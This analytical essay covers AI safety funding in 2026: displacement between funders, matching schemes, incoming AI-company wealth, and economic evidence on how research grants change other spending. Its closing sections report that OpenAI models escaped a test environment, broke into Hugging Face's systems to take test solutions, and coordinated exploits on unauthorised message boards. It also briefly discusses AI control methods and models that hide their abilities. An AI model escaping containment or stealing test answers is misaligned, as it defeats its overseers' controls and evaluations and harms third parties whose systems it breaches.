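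Coefficient Giving also argues that, because many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, a dollar from someone else can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on its next-best grant, so the unlocked dollar is not new money. If the next-best grant is worth 1 per dollar and the grantee's work is worth *v*, the outside dollar adds *v* directly and another *v* − 1 by moving the Good Ventures dollar, for a total of 2*v* − 1. The total is 2 if the grantee is 1.5 times as good as the next-best grant, and 5 if it is three times as good. If the grantee is no better than the next-best grant, the match adds nothing.

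This works only if the grantee would turn down the extra Good Ventures money. Todd wrote that groups eligible for Good Ventures funding often got 80 per cent of their income from it. A group that would prefer 40 per cent but accepts 80 isn't holding to a limit, so an outside dollar may replace a Good Ventures dollar. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists independence and protection against changes in the funding environment as benefits of having several backers, but does not mention a cap on any backer's funding.

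Coefficient Giving has not published the calculations behind its range, and both it and Todd are insiders making judgments. The range also predates the surge of 2026. Tripling a budget should make the marginal grant worse, which would raise the multiple for projects that Good Ventures won't fund. But new funders have also been supporting those projects, which would lower the multiple.

### Matched and conditional money

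Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has tried to design his giving to attract other donors. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, a group can ask for part of its grant as a pledge to match outside donations. The group chooses the rate, for example 25 cents or $4 for each dollar it raises. The fund's algorithm favours such requests because it attributes the outside donations to the pledge.

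That credit may be too generous. A donation counts even if the donor had promised it before the pledge existed, or never heard of the pledge. Suppose a group has regular supporters who would give $100,000 anyway. The group can use their donations to claim a one-to-one matching pledge of $100,000, even though the pledge attracted no new donations. Groups may exclude regular donors from the match, but they don't have to. The fund has other aims, such as letting outside donors influence how much a group receives, and a match can achieve that without attracting new money.

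Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on the condition that others gave another $10 million, which looks like a stronger incentive. But other funders had already tentatively committed at least $14 million when the platform launched (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*), so the condition was on course to be met from the start. Some of those funders may have joined because of Tallinn's offer. About $2 million of their commitments came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which already had the money.

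Under the platform's rules, two funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a funder with $10 million might plan to pay $150,000 for a project. If a funder with $5 million joins and wants the project just as much, the first pays $100,000 and the second pays $50,000. The $50,000 the first funder saves goes to the next project on its list. Displaced money therefore stays in the round, but it may not go to AI safety, since Tallinn's past giving has included longevity research and legal rights for rivers. The rules also let a funder reduce its total budget after seeing what the others plan to give, so money can still leave the round.

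The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows a rare comparison of one donor's giving before and after another joined. It recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025, with Tallinn as its funder. In 2026 Moskovitz joined the main round and gave $29.0 million, and Tallinn still gave $34.1 million, according to Manifund. If Tallinn had cut his giving by 50 cents for each dollar from Moskovitz, as in the simplest model of a donor who cares only about total funding, he would have given about $20 million.

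This is only one case, and nobody knows what Tallinn would have given alone in 2026. The comparison also doesn't show whether Moskovitz's $29 million would otherwise have gone to safety groups through Coefficient Giving. If it would have, the round changed who chose the grants but added no money to the field.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations to make small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects, shrank as the large funders grew. Manifund puts the fund's giving at $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. The fund closed in August 2026.

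*Closing the LTFF* (2026), the announcement by the fund's outgoing managers, notes that few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, and that several now run large programmes. But it puts more weight on other reasons for closing. The managers thought they had better uses for their time, and the grants that most excited them were often legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The remaining $3.7 million is going to existing applicants and to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, so little or none of it has left the field.

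The work has continued on a larger scale. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, while the Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 grants in nine years. But BlueDot's backers include Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025, so a fund that drew on many donors has been replaced by one that relies heavily on the field's largest donor.

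Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, and Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it can't rely on its evaluation of the old Long-Term Future Fund to judge the new one. Small donors who want someone else to choose their grants therefore have fewer vetted options, and some may give to another cause. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient Giving's position in some fields to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. A group that the main funder rejects has few others to apply to, even when total funding is rising.

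### Is the money coming out of global health?

Coefficient Giving's other causes have grown along with AI safety, though they should have shrunk or stalled if safety were taking money from them. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for the 2026 recommendations of GiveWell, which finds cost-effective health charities. In July 2026 it raised that to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Its biosecurity grants also rose, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

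This comparison has the same problem as comparing government grants with private donations after a hurricane, because something else raised both at once. When Coefficient Giving announced the original $175 million, it reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. It now also expects much more money from other donors than it did then. Health might have received even more if AI safety had not competed for the money.

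Concern about AI may even have helped health charities in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that transformative AI, if the world navigates it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for health aid later. That is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner, but doing so leaves less for later years.

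The $1 billion may also push other donors out of global health. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its total grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025. The commitment alone is roughly equal to that total. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that GiveWell's marginal grants will now do less good per dollar, and calls it rational for some donors to give elsewhere in response. If some of them choose AI safety, the commitment to global health will have increased funding for safety work.

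### Money that has not arrived

Donations of AI companies' shares may far exceed anything the field has handled. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That is about 60 times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety this year. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

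These sums are not equally secure. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion in late October and gained more than $30 billion within a month, but it could lose as much just as quickly. Anthropic matches employees' donations at up to three to one (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

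The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares in OpenAI, which were worth $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025 and about $220 billion by May 2026, according to *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning preparing society for the risks of AI. In June it was still finalising its first resilience grants, worth about $130 million, according to *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). Those grants amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the value of its shares.

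Ransohoff's widely shared estimate is that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. According to a reply in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the rich have tended to give away only 1 to 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year, whereas Ransohoff assumes about 10. At the historical rate, the added giving would be roughly $4–6 billion. The reply also says the estimate could be far too low. In either case, AI safety would get only part of the money, because charities working on global health and animal welfare are courting the same donors.

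Existing funders are already reacting to this money. A funder that wants to keep the field's total funding steady will give more now and less later if it expects new donors. For example, a funder with $100 million to spend over two years would give $50 million a year if there were no other donors. If it expects new donors to give $60 million in the second year, it would give $80 million in the first year and $20 million in the second, so that the field gets $80 million each year. But if the new donors never arrive, the field's funding drops from $80 million to $20 million.

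Coefficient Giving is making this bet in global health and is also planning for new donors in AI safety. It judges in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that future health funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. Expected funding for AI safety has disappeared before. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, began making large grants in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November, leaving some grantees without money they had planned on.

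*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that AI safety needs a similar surge, directed at very small and new groups. Large donors will need organisations that can absorb their money, and those organisations must first get started. On this argument, a $25,000 grant today could make a much larger grant possible in 2028. The grant would add little if the founders could have raised the money elsewhere or if the expected large donations never come.

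### Too few people to give it away

The thirteen funders in Manifund's table employ about 140 full-time-equivalent staff on AI safety, including a share of operations staff, and expect to give about $1.85 billion this year. That is around $13 million per person. At that rate, giving an extra $5 billion a year would require nearly 400 more people.

Coefficient Giving has responded by simplifying its process. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving says it approved $10 million for a new mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. Other funders spread the work among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can each give away roughly $400,000 to $500,000 quickly. It isn't clear how far either approach can grow before the quality of decisions suffers. The Survival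 and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was more than twice the top of its forecast, and the chief executive of the company that runs the fund said the process had caused confusion and delays.

Not everyone thinks more grantmakers would solve the problem. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers doubt that evaluators' hours are the largest bottleneck, and think the field struggles more to notice important ideas and act on them. The Transformative AI Fund's launch post says the shortage is of organisations and people able to found them. These shortages are connected, since a grantmaker with more time can look for founders, but more staff won't help much if there are few to find.

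The shortage also affects how useful a small donor can be. Giving to a large fund with a backlog adds to the backlog, but a donor who finds a promising project and checks it carefully saves a busy grantmaker some of that work. Todd recommended this role to small donors because Coefficient Giving can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000. If the project does well, Coefficient Giving may later take over its funding, and the small donor can fund another.

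### Funding from the companies under scrutiny

Much of the new money would come from people whose wealth depends on the success of Anthropic or OpenAI. Some of the groups they might support test those companies' models or campaign for laws to restrain them. Donors could influence these groups without making threats. If donors from AI companies mostly prefer technical research, groups that want to slow the companies down will grow more slowly than the rest of the field, and their staff may notice which projects attract money. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, since all but one of its directors are also voting members of the company's board.

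However, Anthropic's employees don't all think alike, and some may want to pay for criticism of their employer. Some funders also take precautions against conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies.

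Displacement could also help if employees' donations cover technical research, because Coefficient Giving and Tallinn could then move their money to work the employees neglect. Tallinn already favours efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. However, both Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, so they are not entirely independent of the wealth they would be balancing. The new donors would also far outspend them by giving several billion dollars a year, if donations reached that level. Some of the neglected work is political campaigning, which a foundation such as Good Ventures cannot legally fund.

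## Does grant money for research raise or lower other research spending?

A research grant can change how much companies and other donors spend on research. Economists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly to find out whether government funding for research and development (R&D) increases the total amount done or only replaces what companies would have spent. Recent evidence suggests that public money usually raises private spending somewhat. But this evidence comes mainly from defence, medicine and manufacturing, where governments generally want companies to build on the research they fund, and a donor to AI safety may not want that.

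### How a grant changes a company's budget

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a company that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. If the company's money costs 10 per cent and it has four possible projects costing $10 million each, with expected returns of 20, 15, 12 and 8 per cent, it funds the first three. The effect of a $10 million grant depends on what the grant pays for.

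| What the grant pays for | Company's own spending ($ million) | Total research spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 30 | 30 |
| The project with a 15 per cent return | 20 | 30 |
| The project with an 8 per cent return | 30 | 40 |
| A laboratory that raises the last project's return to 11 per cent | 40 | 50 |

A grant for the 15 per cent project only saves the company $10 million, because the company would have done that project anyway. A grant for the 8 per cent project adds its full amount to research spending, because the company had no plans to do that work. The laboratory adds twice its cost, because the company can use it for the last project, which is now worth paying for.

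Grants can raise private research spending by training scientists whom companies later hire and by producing knowledge that suggests new projects. A small company that struggles to borrow may also find investors more easily once a government agency has backed it. But grants can lower private spending too. If specialised engineers are scarce, a public project may hire them away from private ones or push up their pay. A company may also drop a project because it expects a subsidised rival to reach the market first.

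In principle, a government can avoid displacing private money by choosing projects that companies would not pay for. David and colleagues note that agencies are under pressure to show a high success rate, which can lead them to pick projects with high private returns. Companies would probably have done many of these anyway. Safety funders also like to back projects that will probably succeed, but a safety project can succeed without earning anyone money. AI companies would fund a larger share of the work themselves in some kinds of safety research than in others.

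Most of this literature treats crowding out as a failure, but David and Hall (2000) question that assumption in *Heart of Darkness*. When companies race for the same prize or try to take each other's customers, they may spend more on research than is good for society, and displacing some of that spending might do no harm. David and Hall found much more theory than evidence for this, and they doubted that a government could target its grants precisely enough to exploit it. Still, their point applies directly to AI safety, where donors would be pleased to displace capabilities work and would lose only if their grants displaced other spending on safety.

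### Following the defence budget

Public and private research spending can rise together without one causing the other, just as government grants and donations can both rise after a hurricane. This can happen when a government supports industries that are already thriving. If it supports struggling industries instead, public spending rises while private spending falls, which makes it look as if the grants displaced private money.

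Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this problem by using defence budgets. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government alter military spending, and they have little to do with how well a particular industry is doing. A rise in the defence budget also affects some industries much more than others, because aerospace depends heavily on defence money and textiles hardly at all. The economists predicted each industry's defence research funding from the national total and fixed industry shares. They used this prediction as an instrument, so their estimate relied only on changes in public funding that came from military and political events.

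Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded R&D. In an earlier version, a 2019 working paper, they estimated the increase at 4.3 per cent, using data on 26 industries in 26 countries and on individual French companies. In that version, companies hired more research staff and pay rose only a little, so most of the extra spending bought extra research.

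The dollar amounts behind these percentages depend on how an industry's research funding is split between the government and companies. If each pays for half, a 5 to 6 per cent rise in company spending after a 10 per cent rise in public spending means that each public dollar brings in 50 to 60 cents. If the government pays for only a tenth, each public dollar brings in $4.50 to $5.40, because companies' spending is nine times the government's. In the 2019 version's example from American aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence R&D in 2002 brought in an estimated $1.6 billion of private R&D, or about 54 cents per dollar.

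The result may not carry over to AI safety for two other reasons. The study counts only public money that companies spent, whereas safety donors mostly fund nonprofits and universities. Defence research contracts can also give companies another reason to invest, because they may expect later orders for the finished product, while a typical safety grant carries no such prospect. The economists tested for this effect in several ways and concluded that it was not a major source of bias.

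### Why studies disagree

David and colleagues collected 33 sets of results on whether public research money adds to private research money or replaces it. In 11 of them, public money replaced private money overall. These included 9 of the 19 results for individual companies or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

Part of the difference may be real, because research funded at one company can help others in the same industry, which a study of that company alone would miss. But studies of whole industries also tend to exaggerate crowding in. When a scientific advance opens up new possibilities, governments and companies both invest more, even if neither is responding to the other. Public money can also inflate private research budgets by raising scientists' pay. David and colleagues considered the studies too different to combine into one answer and treated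 their count as a description of the literature.

The dollar estimates also vary widely. Among the industry studies in the review, Lichtenberg found that an extra federal dollar reduced private R&D by 8 cents, while Levin and Reiss found that it increased private R&D by 7 to 74 cents. A decline isn't always a loss. Irwin and Klenow found that American chip makers that joined a government-supported research consortium cut their own R&D, and suggested that they did so because members no longer needed to duplicate each other's work.

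Gullo, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the economic and budgetary effects of research investments*, reviewed newer evidence and concluded that federal R&D adds to private R&D. They cite a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens, based on changes in American research budgets since 1947, in which private R&D rose by about 20 cents for each extra federal dollar. In an older comparison of countries, private R&D rose by 70 cents per government dollar.

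Gullo and colleagues contrast this with the US Congressional Budget Office's assumption that, for federal investment in general, others (mainly state and local governments) cut their own investment by a third of any federal increase. The office based that figure on studies of highway spending. A state that gets a federal road has less need to build its own, but a research result can make the next project more worthwhile. Some safety grants are more like roads. If one donor pays for a field's only training course in a city, a second donor has little reason to pay for another.

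### From medical grants to company patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants in a way that comes close to a natural experiment. Expert committees score each application, and each institute funds its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) looked at applications within 25 places of the cut-off. Among grants funded in this range, a better rank did not predict more publications or patents.

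If chance alone decided which of these borderline applications won, about half of those in each research area would be funded on average. Some areas had more than half funded and others had fewer. Azoulay and colleagues treated the difference as a chance gain or loss in funding and counted the patents that companies later obtained in each area.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. A simpler method, which compared changes in funding across research areas, gave 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error, but it could not rule out that the NIH had put more money into areas that were already promising.

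If NIH grants had completely displaced the companies' own work, the total number of company patents would not have risen. But the study measured patents rather than research spending, and companies can produce more patents while spending less. Azoulay and colleagues mention that this could happen if companies hire NIH-trained researchers or learn from public research which ideas are worth pursuing.

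Half of the patents from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Earlier studies measured results only in the intended disease area, so they missed almost half of the effect.

### When companies follow safety money

These studies suggest that public research attracts private money most readily when companies can use the results. David and colleagues describe a study by Lerner in which US government grants to small technology companies had only a limited effect on sales and employment, except in areas where venture capitalists were also active. Similarly, AI safety work that also improves a product should attract company money more easily than a campaign for regulation would, but it is also more likely to help companies build more powerful systems.

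A donor's purpose doesn't stop a grant from raising other research spending. Governments fund defence research for military reasons, yet it raised civilian companies' research spending. Moretti and colleagues found that it also raised private R&D in the same industry in other countries. Funding basic research wouldn't obviously prevent such spillovers either. Gullo and colleagues report evidence that publicly funded research draws more on basic science than private research does, and that its benefits spread across a wider range of technologies. Secrecy might limit the spread, as critics of defence research have long complained, but most safety researchers need to publish for others to use their work.

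Money that companies spend in response to a safety grant could go to safety or capabilities work. Suppose it all went to capabilities. At the 20 cents per dollar that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, the grant would still be worthwhile if the break-even ratio were above 0.2. At 70 cents, the ratio would have to be above 0.7. Kidd guessed that it was 5 to 10, but for people instead of dollars. Crowding in is therefore unlikely to make a grant harmful if companies respond to safety grants about as strongly as they have responded to government grants.

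The result looks less reassuring in percentages. If this year's safety philanthropy led the big technology companies to raise their capital spending plans of up to $828 billion by 1 per cent, the increase would be over $8 billion, or about $4.50 for each philanthropic dollar. None of the studies of defence or medicine involved such a lopsided mix of funders, so they can't show whether the response in cents per dollar or in percentages is the better guide. For an ordinary research grant, the figure in cents seems more likely to carry over, because the results can only be useful to a small part of a company's work, but that reasoning wouldn't apply to a method that every company adopts.

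Research funding can also take years to affect private spending. In a study of American drug companies that David and colleagues describe, Toole found that public basic research raised private R&D after six to eight years. AI companies can adopt a published method much faster than a drug company can turn a discovery into a medicine. But if the delay in AI were similarly long, and Coefficient Giving is right that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, much of the private response would come too late to matter.

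### Whether anyone replaces a lost grant

When a donor stops paying for research, other funders may cut their spending too instead of taking over. In another study that David and colleagues review, Mansfield and Switzer asked research executives at 25 companies about federal support for energy research. Their answers suggested that an extra federal dollar led the companies to spend 6 cents more of their own money over the first two years, while losing a federal dollar led them to spend 25 cents less over two years and another 19 cents less in the third.

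Nearly all of this evidence concerns governments, and private foundations are usually much smaller. Azoulay and colleagues cite 2008 figures showing that the NIH funded 28 per cent of American medical research and foundations funded 4 per cent. A cut of one-seventh in the NIH's share would have equalled all foundation spending on this research. Foundations were therefore unlikely to be able to replace more than a small part of the research grants that the US government cut in 2025, if the cuts lasted. Their size doesn't show how much they did replace, or what they stopped funding to do so.

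Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, is in a similar position to the NIH. If it withdrew its expected $1 billion for 2026, the other funders in Manifund's table would have to more than double their $850 million to replace it, but they could easily replace a $50,000 grant from a small donor. Based on size alone, a large funder's total giving is harder to replace than any one of its grants.

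### Applicants who just missed out

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), the economists Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who scored just well enough to win an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should have been about equally good, so the later work of those who missed shows roughly what the winners would have done without the grant. Winning led to only about one more publication over the next five years.

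Research money may still achieve more than this suggests, because many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Suppose that a grant lets a scientist with no other funding write four more papers, and that three-quarters of rejected applicants get an equally large grant from someone else. Winners will then write only one more paper than rejected applicants on average, and that is the grant's effect on the applicant. The effect on the field may be closer to four papers, since the rejected applicants' replacement money could have supported other scientists. If those scientists were just as productive, the first donor's grant would have added four papers to the field, three of them written by people it never funded.

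Researchers can make a simpler version of this comparison for smaller programmes. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* followed applicants to a Harvard programme for early-career medical researchers. Of 65 awardees, 72 per cent later won NIH funding, compared with 58 per cent of 180 rejected applicants. The two groups published at similar rates.

A report on the awardees alone would have listed 47 successes. If the awardees would otherwise have done as well as the rejected applicants, about 38 of the 47 would have won NIH funding anyway, and the programme accounts for about nine. That estimate is uncertain, because the gap of 14 percentage points between the two groups' success rates has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 27. It may also be too high, because the selectors seem to have picked stronger applicants. Within their first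 year, 9 per cent of awardees had won NIH funding, compared with 2 per cent of rejected applicants, and the training is unlikely to have made much difference that early. The study left these early winners out of the main comparison, but the remaining awardees may have been stronger too.

*The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of Russian grants in medicine, found no difference between awarded and rejected applicants in articles, citations or higher doctorates, after adjusting for how much they had published before. It also reviewed similar research and found no randomised trials. The effects reported in that research varied considerably between studies, with up to six extra articles per person in one physics programme.

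No AI safety funder appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Some grants can't be studied this way, since nobody narrowly missed getting the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution. Small grants and training places are much better suited to it. A study needs about 180 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as Harvard's, and roughly 750 in each to have the same chance of detecting one half as large. BlueDot Impact has made 1,276 small grants, which would be enough if it kept scores and contact details for the applicants it rejected.

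AI safety's small circle of funders would complicate the results. As with the NIH, some rejected applicants may get money elsewhere. Others may struggle to raise money because donors take the rejection as a bad sign. The comparison would then overstate the programme's benefit, because part of the gap would come from harm caused by the rejection. A funder could separate these effects by asking rejected applicants what other money they applied for and received.

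A study of AI safety grants should mainly measure whether people are doing safety work, capabilities work or something else several years later, rather than what they publish. Safety grants are often meant to change what people work on, and this can be expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that when the NIH offered money for research on chosen topics, it took a substantial amount to move scientists even a short way from their usual work. An academic who already studies how neural networks fail may accept a safety grant and carry on much as before. The Harvard comparison of NIH funding would be a poor model for such a study because it included only people who had stayed in the same broad field of medical research.

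The strongest design would be a lottery among borderline applicants. The NIH evidence suggests that a funder need not lose much by this, since rank did not predict results for grants close to the cut-off. Scores do seem to predict results across the full range of funded NIH grants, so the lottery should cover only applicants whom selectors find hard to rank. With 400 applicants for 100 places, for example, a programme could admit the best 60, reject the weakest 260 and draw lots for the other 40 places among the remaining 80. Five such rounds would produce 200 lottery winners and 200 losers to compare.

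Following people for years takes work. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* calls for many more studies of scientists' long-term employment and wants US agencies to pay for databases that link research grants to earnings records. It also advises an organisation with a large government grant to pilot this data work. A safety funder could start without such a database. The Harvard study found publication records for 361 rejected applicants, and a similar search of job histories would show how many people rejected by a safety programme later joined a frontier lab.

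## Would AI companies and governments pay for the same safety work anyway?

AI companies and governments can afford far more safety work than philanthropists can, and both have their own reasons to pay for some of it. A donor who funds that part mostly saves them money.

This worry became more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test and OpenAI responded with costly new safeguards. One argument made to donors that September was that safety spending tends to return to an equilibrium level after something pushes it up or down. On this view, grants for the kind of work companies already do have almost no lasting effect, while grants for policy advocacy or unusually ambitious research can have a large one.

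### Spending until it stops paying

A company that wants to make money will spend on safety until another dollar of safety work is worth no more to it than another dollar of capabilities work. Suppose a company reaches this point when it spends $40 million a year on filters that block dangerous requests. If a donor pays for $10 million of equally good filters and gives them away, the company can cut its own spending to $30 million, keep its products as safe as they would have been, and have $10 million more for capabilities. The same reasoning applies to someone who takes a safety job that the company would otherwise have filled with an equally good candidate.

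This reasoning assumes that the work the donor funds is a close substitute for the company's own. If only half of that work is useful to the company, the company saves $5 million instead of $10 million. The reasoning also assumes that the company knows what is in its interest and can find people to do the work.

Published research complicates the arithmetic because every company can use it. Suppose three companies would otherwise spend $40 million, $15 million and nothing on some kind of safety work, and a donor pays for $10 million of published research equally useful to all three.

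| Company | Own spending before the grant ($ million) | Own spending after it ($ million) | Safety work it can use before ($ million) | Safety work it can use after ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The grant makes C safer and leaves A and B as safe as before, because they have only stopped paying separately for the same research. Total safety spending, including the donor's $10 million, falls from $55 million to $45 million, so counting only money would make the grant look like a loss. If A and B put the $20 million they save into capabilities work, the grant is still worthwhile as long as the break-even ratio is above 2.

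The gain depends entirely on C using the research. A company that spends nothing on safety may ignore free safety research too, since building a method into a product takes engineers' time and may make the product slower.

OpenAI promised to spend more on safety than its commercial interests seemed to require. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team would have four years to use it. The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold each year, the pledged amount would be less than 0.1 per cent of the company's 2027 total. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing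 power.

Nobody could enforce the pledge, and spending fell back much as the equilibrium argument would predict. But this also means a donor who funded long-range alignment research in 2023 probably displaced little of OpenAI's own, because the company turned out to want less of it than it had announced.

Companies disclose too little for anyone to test the argument directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions heavy investment in alignment and safety research but gives no budget or staff count. No frontier lab seems to publish either figure regularly. If a lab cut its safety budget by $10 million after a donor funded similar work, outsiders would probably never find out.

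### Failures that bring in money

The second part of the argument is that visible AI failures worry companies, governments and the public, who then pay for more safety work or require it by law. As that work makes failures rarer, people worry less, and spending levels off or falls. A grant that prevents failures therefore also prevents some of the spending those failures would have caused.

A small model can show how much this might matter. Let *d* be the safety effort needed to prevent all visible failures, *E* the actual effort and *G* the part that donors pay for. Suppose companies and governments respond to the remaining failures by spending *k* dollars for each dollar of shortfall. Then

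*E = k(d − E) + G*, and so *E = (kd + G)/(1 + k)*

Each dollar from donors therefore adds 1/(1 + *k*) dollars to total spending. If *d* is $100 million and *k* is 4, companies and governments spend $80 million when donors give nothing. If donors then give $10 million, companies and governments cut their spending to $72 million, and the total rises by only $2 million. If *k* is 1, the same $10 million adds $5 million. Nobody has measured *k*, and it is probably different for a company that has just had an accident than for a government that has only read about it.

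Some safety work does not reduce visible failures today, such as research on how to verify an international treaty or how to align much more capable systems. In the model, a dollar spent on such work adds a full dollar to total safety spending, because companies and governments stay as worried as before.

The argument can imply that preventing a frightening but containable incident could do harm, because the incident might bring about strict regulation or a treaty. This is a reason to develop AI control methods, which are meant to stop a model from doing serious damage even if it tries to, but to delay using them until models could do something irreversible. The delay would work only if companies could tell when that point was near, which would be harder with models that are good at hiding their abilities. A mistake could be catastrophic, and incidents would harm people in the meantime.

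People might not respond to a failure sensibly, either. They may fix the wrong thing, or lose interest before a law passes.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal test of the models' hacking skills. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. The models found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet, then took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database.

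OpenAI tightened its infrastructure controls and accepted slower research as a result. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had also paused some of its frontier training. The extra computing power for monitoring could be worth more than any grant. A 20 per cent overhead on $5 billion of computing, for example, would cost $1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

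This seems to fit the equilibrium argument, but the break-in was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this evidence prompted OpenAI to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. A test result, not only an accident, can therefore lead a company to spend more. If so, grants for better tests could increase company spending, while grants for better safeguards might reduce it.

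The effect varied across the industry. Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training. Anthropic may have judged its existing safeguards adequate, or it may have found a rival's accident less persuasive than it would have found one of its own.

OpenAI also took time to work out what had gone wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Companies tend to pay to fix the problem they think they have, and a break-in gives them more reason to fund better security than research into why a model tried to break in.

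The thermostat works best if small failures come before large ones and people notice them. The record here is mixed. The day before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, it described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing that model, so the smaller failure did bring a response, though a smaller one.

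But other early trouble had much less effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unauthorised message board that its models created before the break-in. According to a headline in the blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which links to earlier coverage, OpenAI trained its models for months while they used message boards to coordinate exploits. If this is right, small failures continued for months, but the large increase in spending came only after a failure that another company noticed. A donor can't count on minor incidents to make companies act in time.

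### What outsiders can add

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent its models from attacking another company, and it had money to spend on prevention, but it still didn't prevent the attack. A company may therefore spend less on safety than would be good for its own business, because its managers misjudge the risk or its teams are in a hurry. In that case, outside research can add something even in an area where the company had good commercial reasons to fund enough work itself.

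However, outsiders would have struggled to prevent this particular incident because they did not control OpenAI's test environment. A better monitoring method would have helped only if OpenAI had chosen to use it there.

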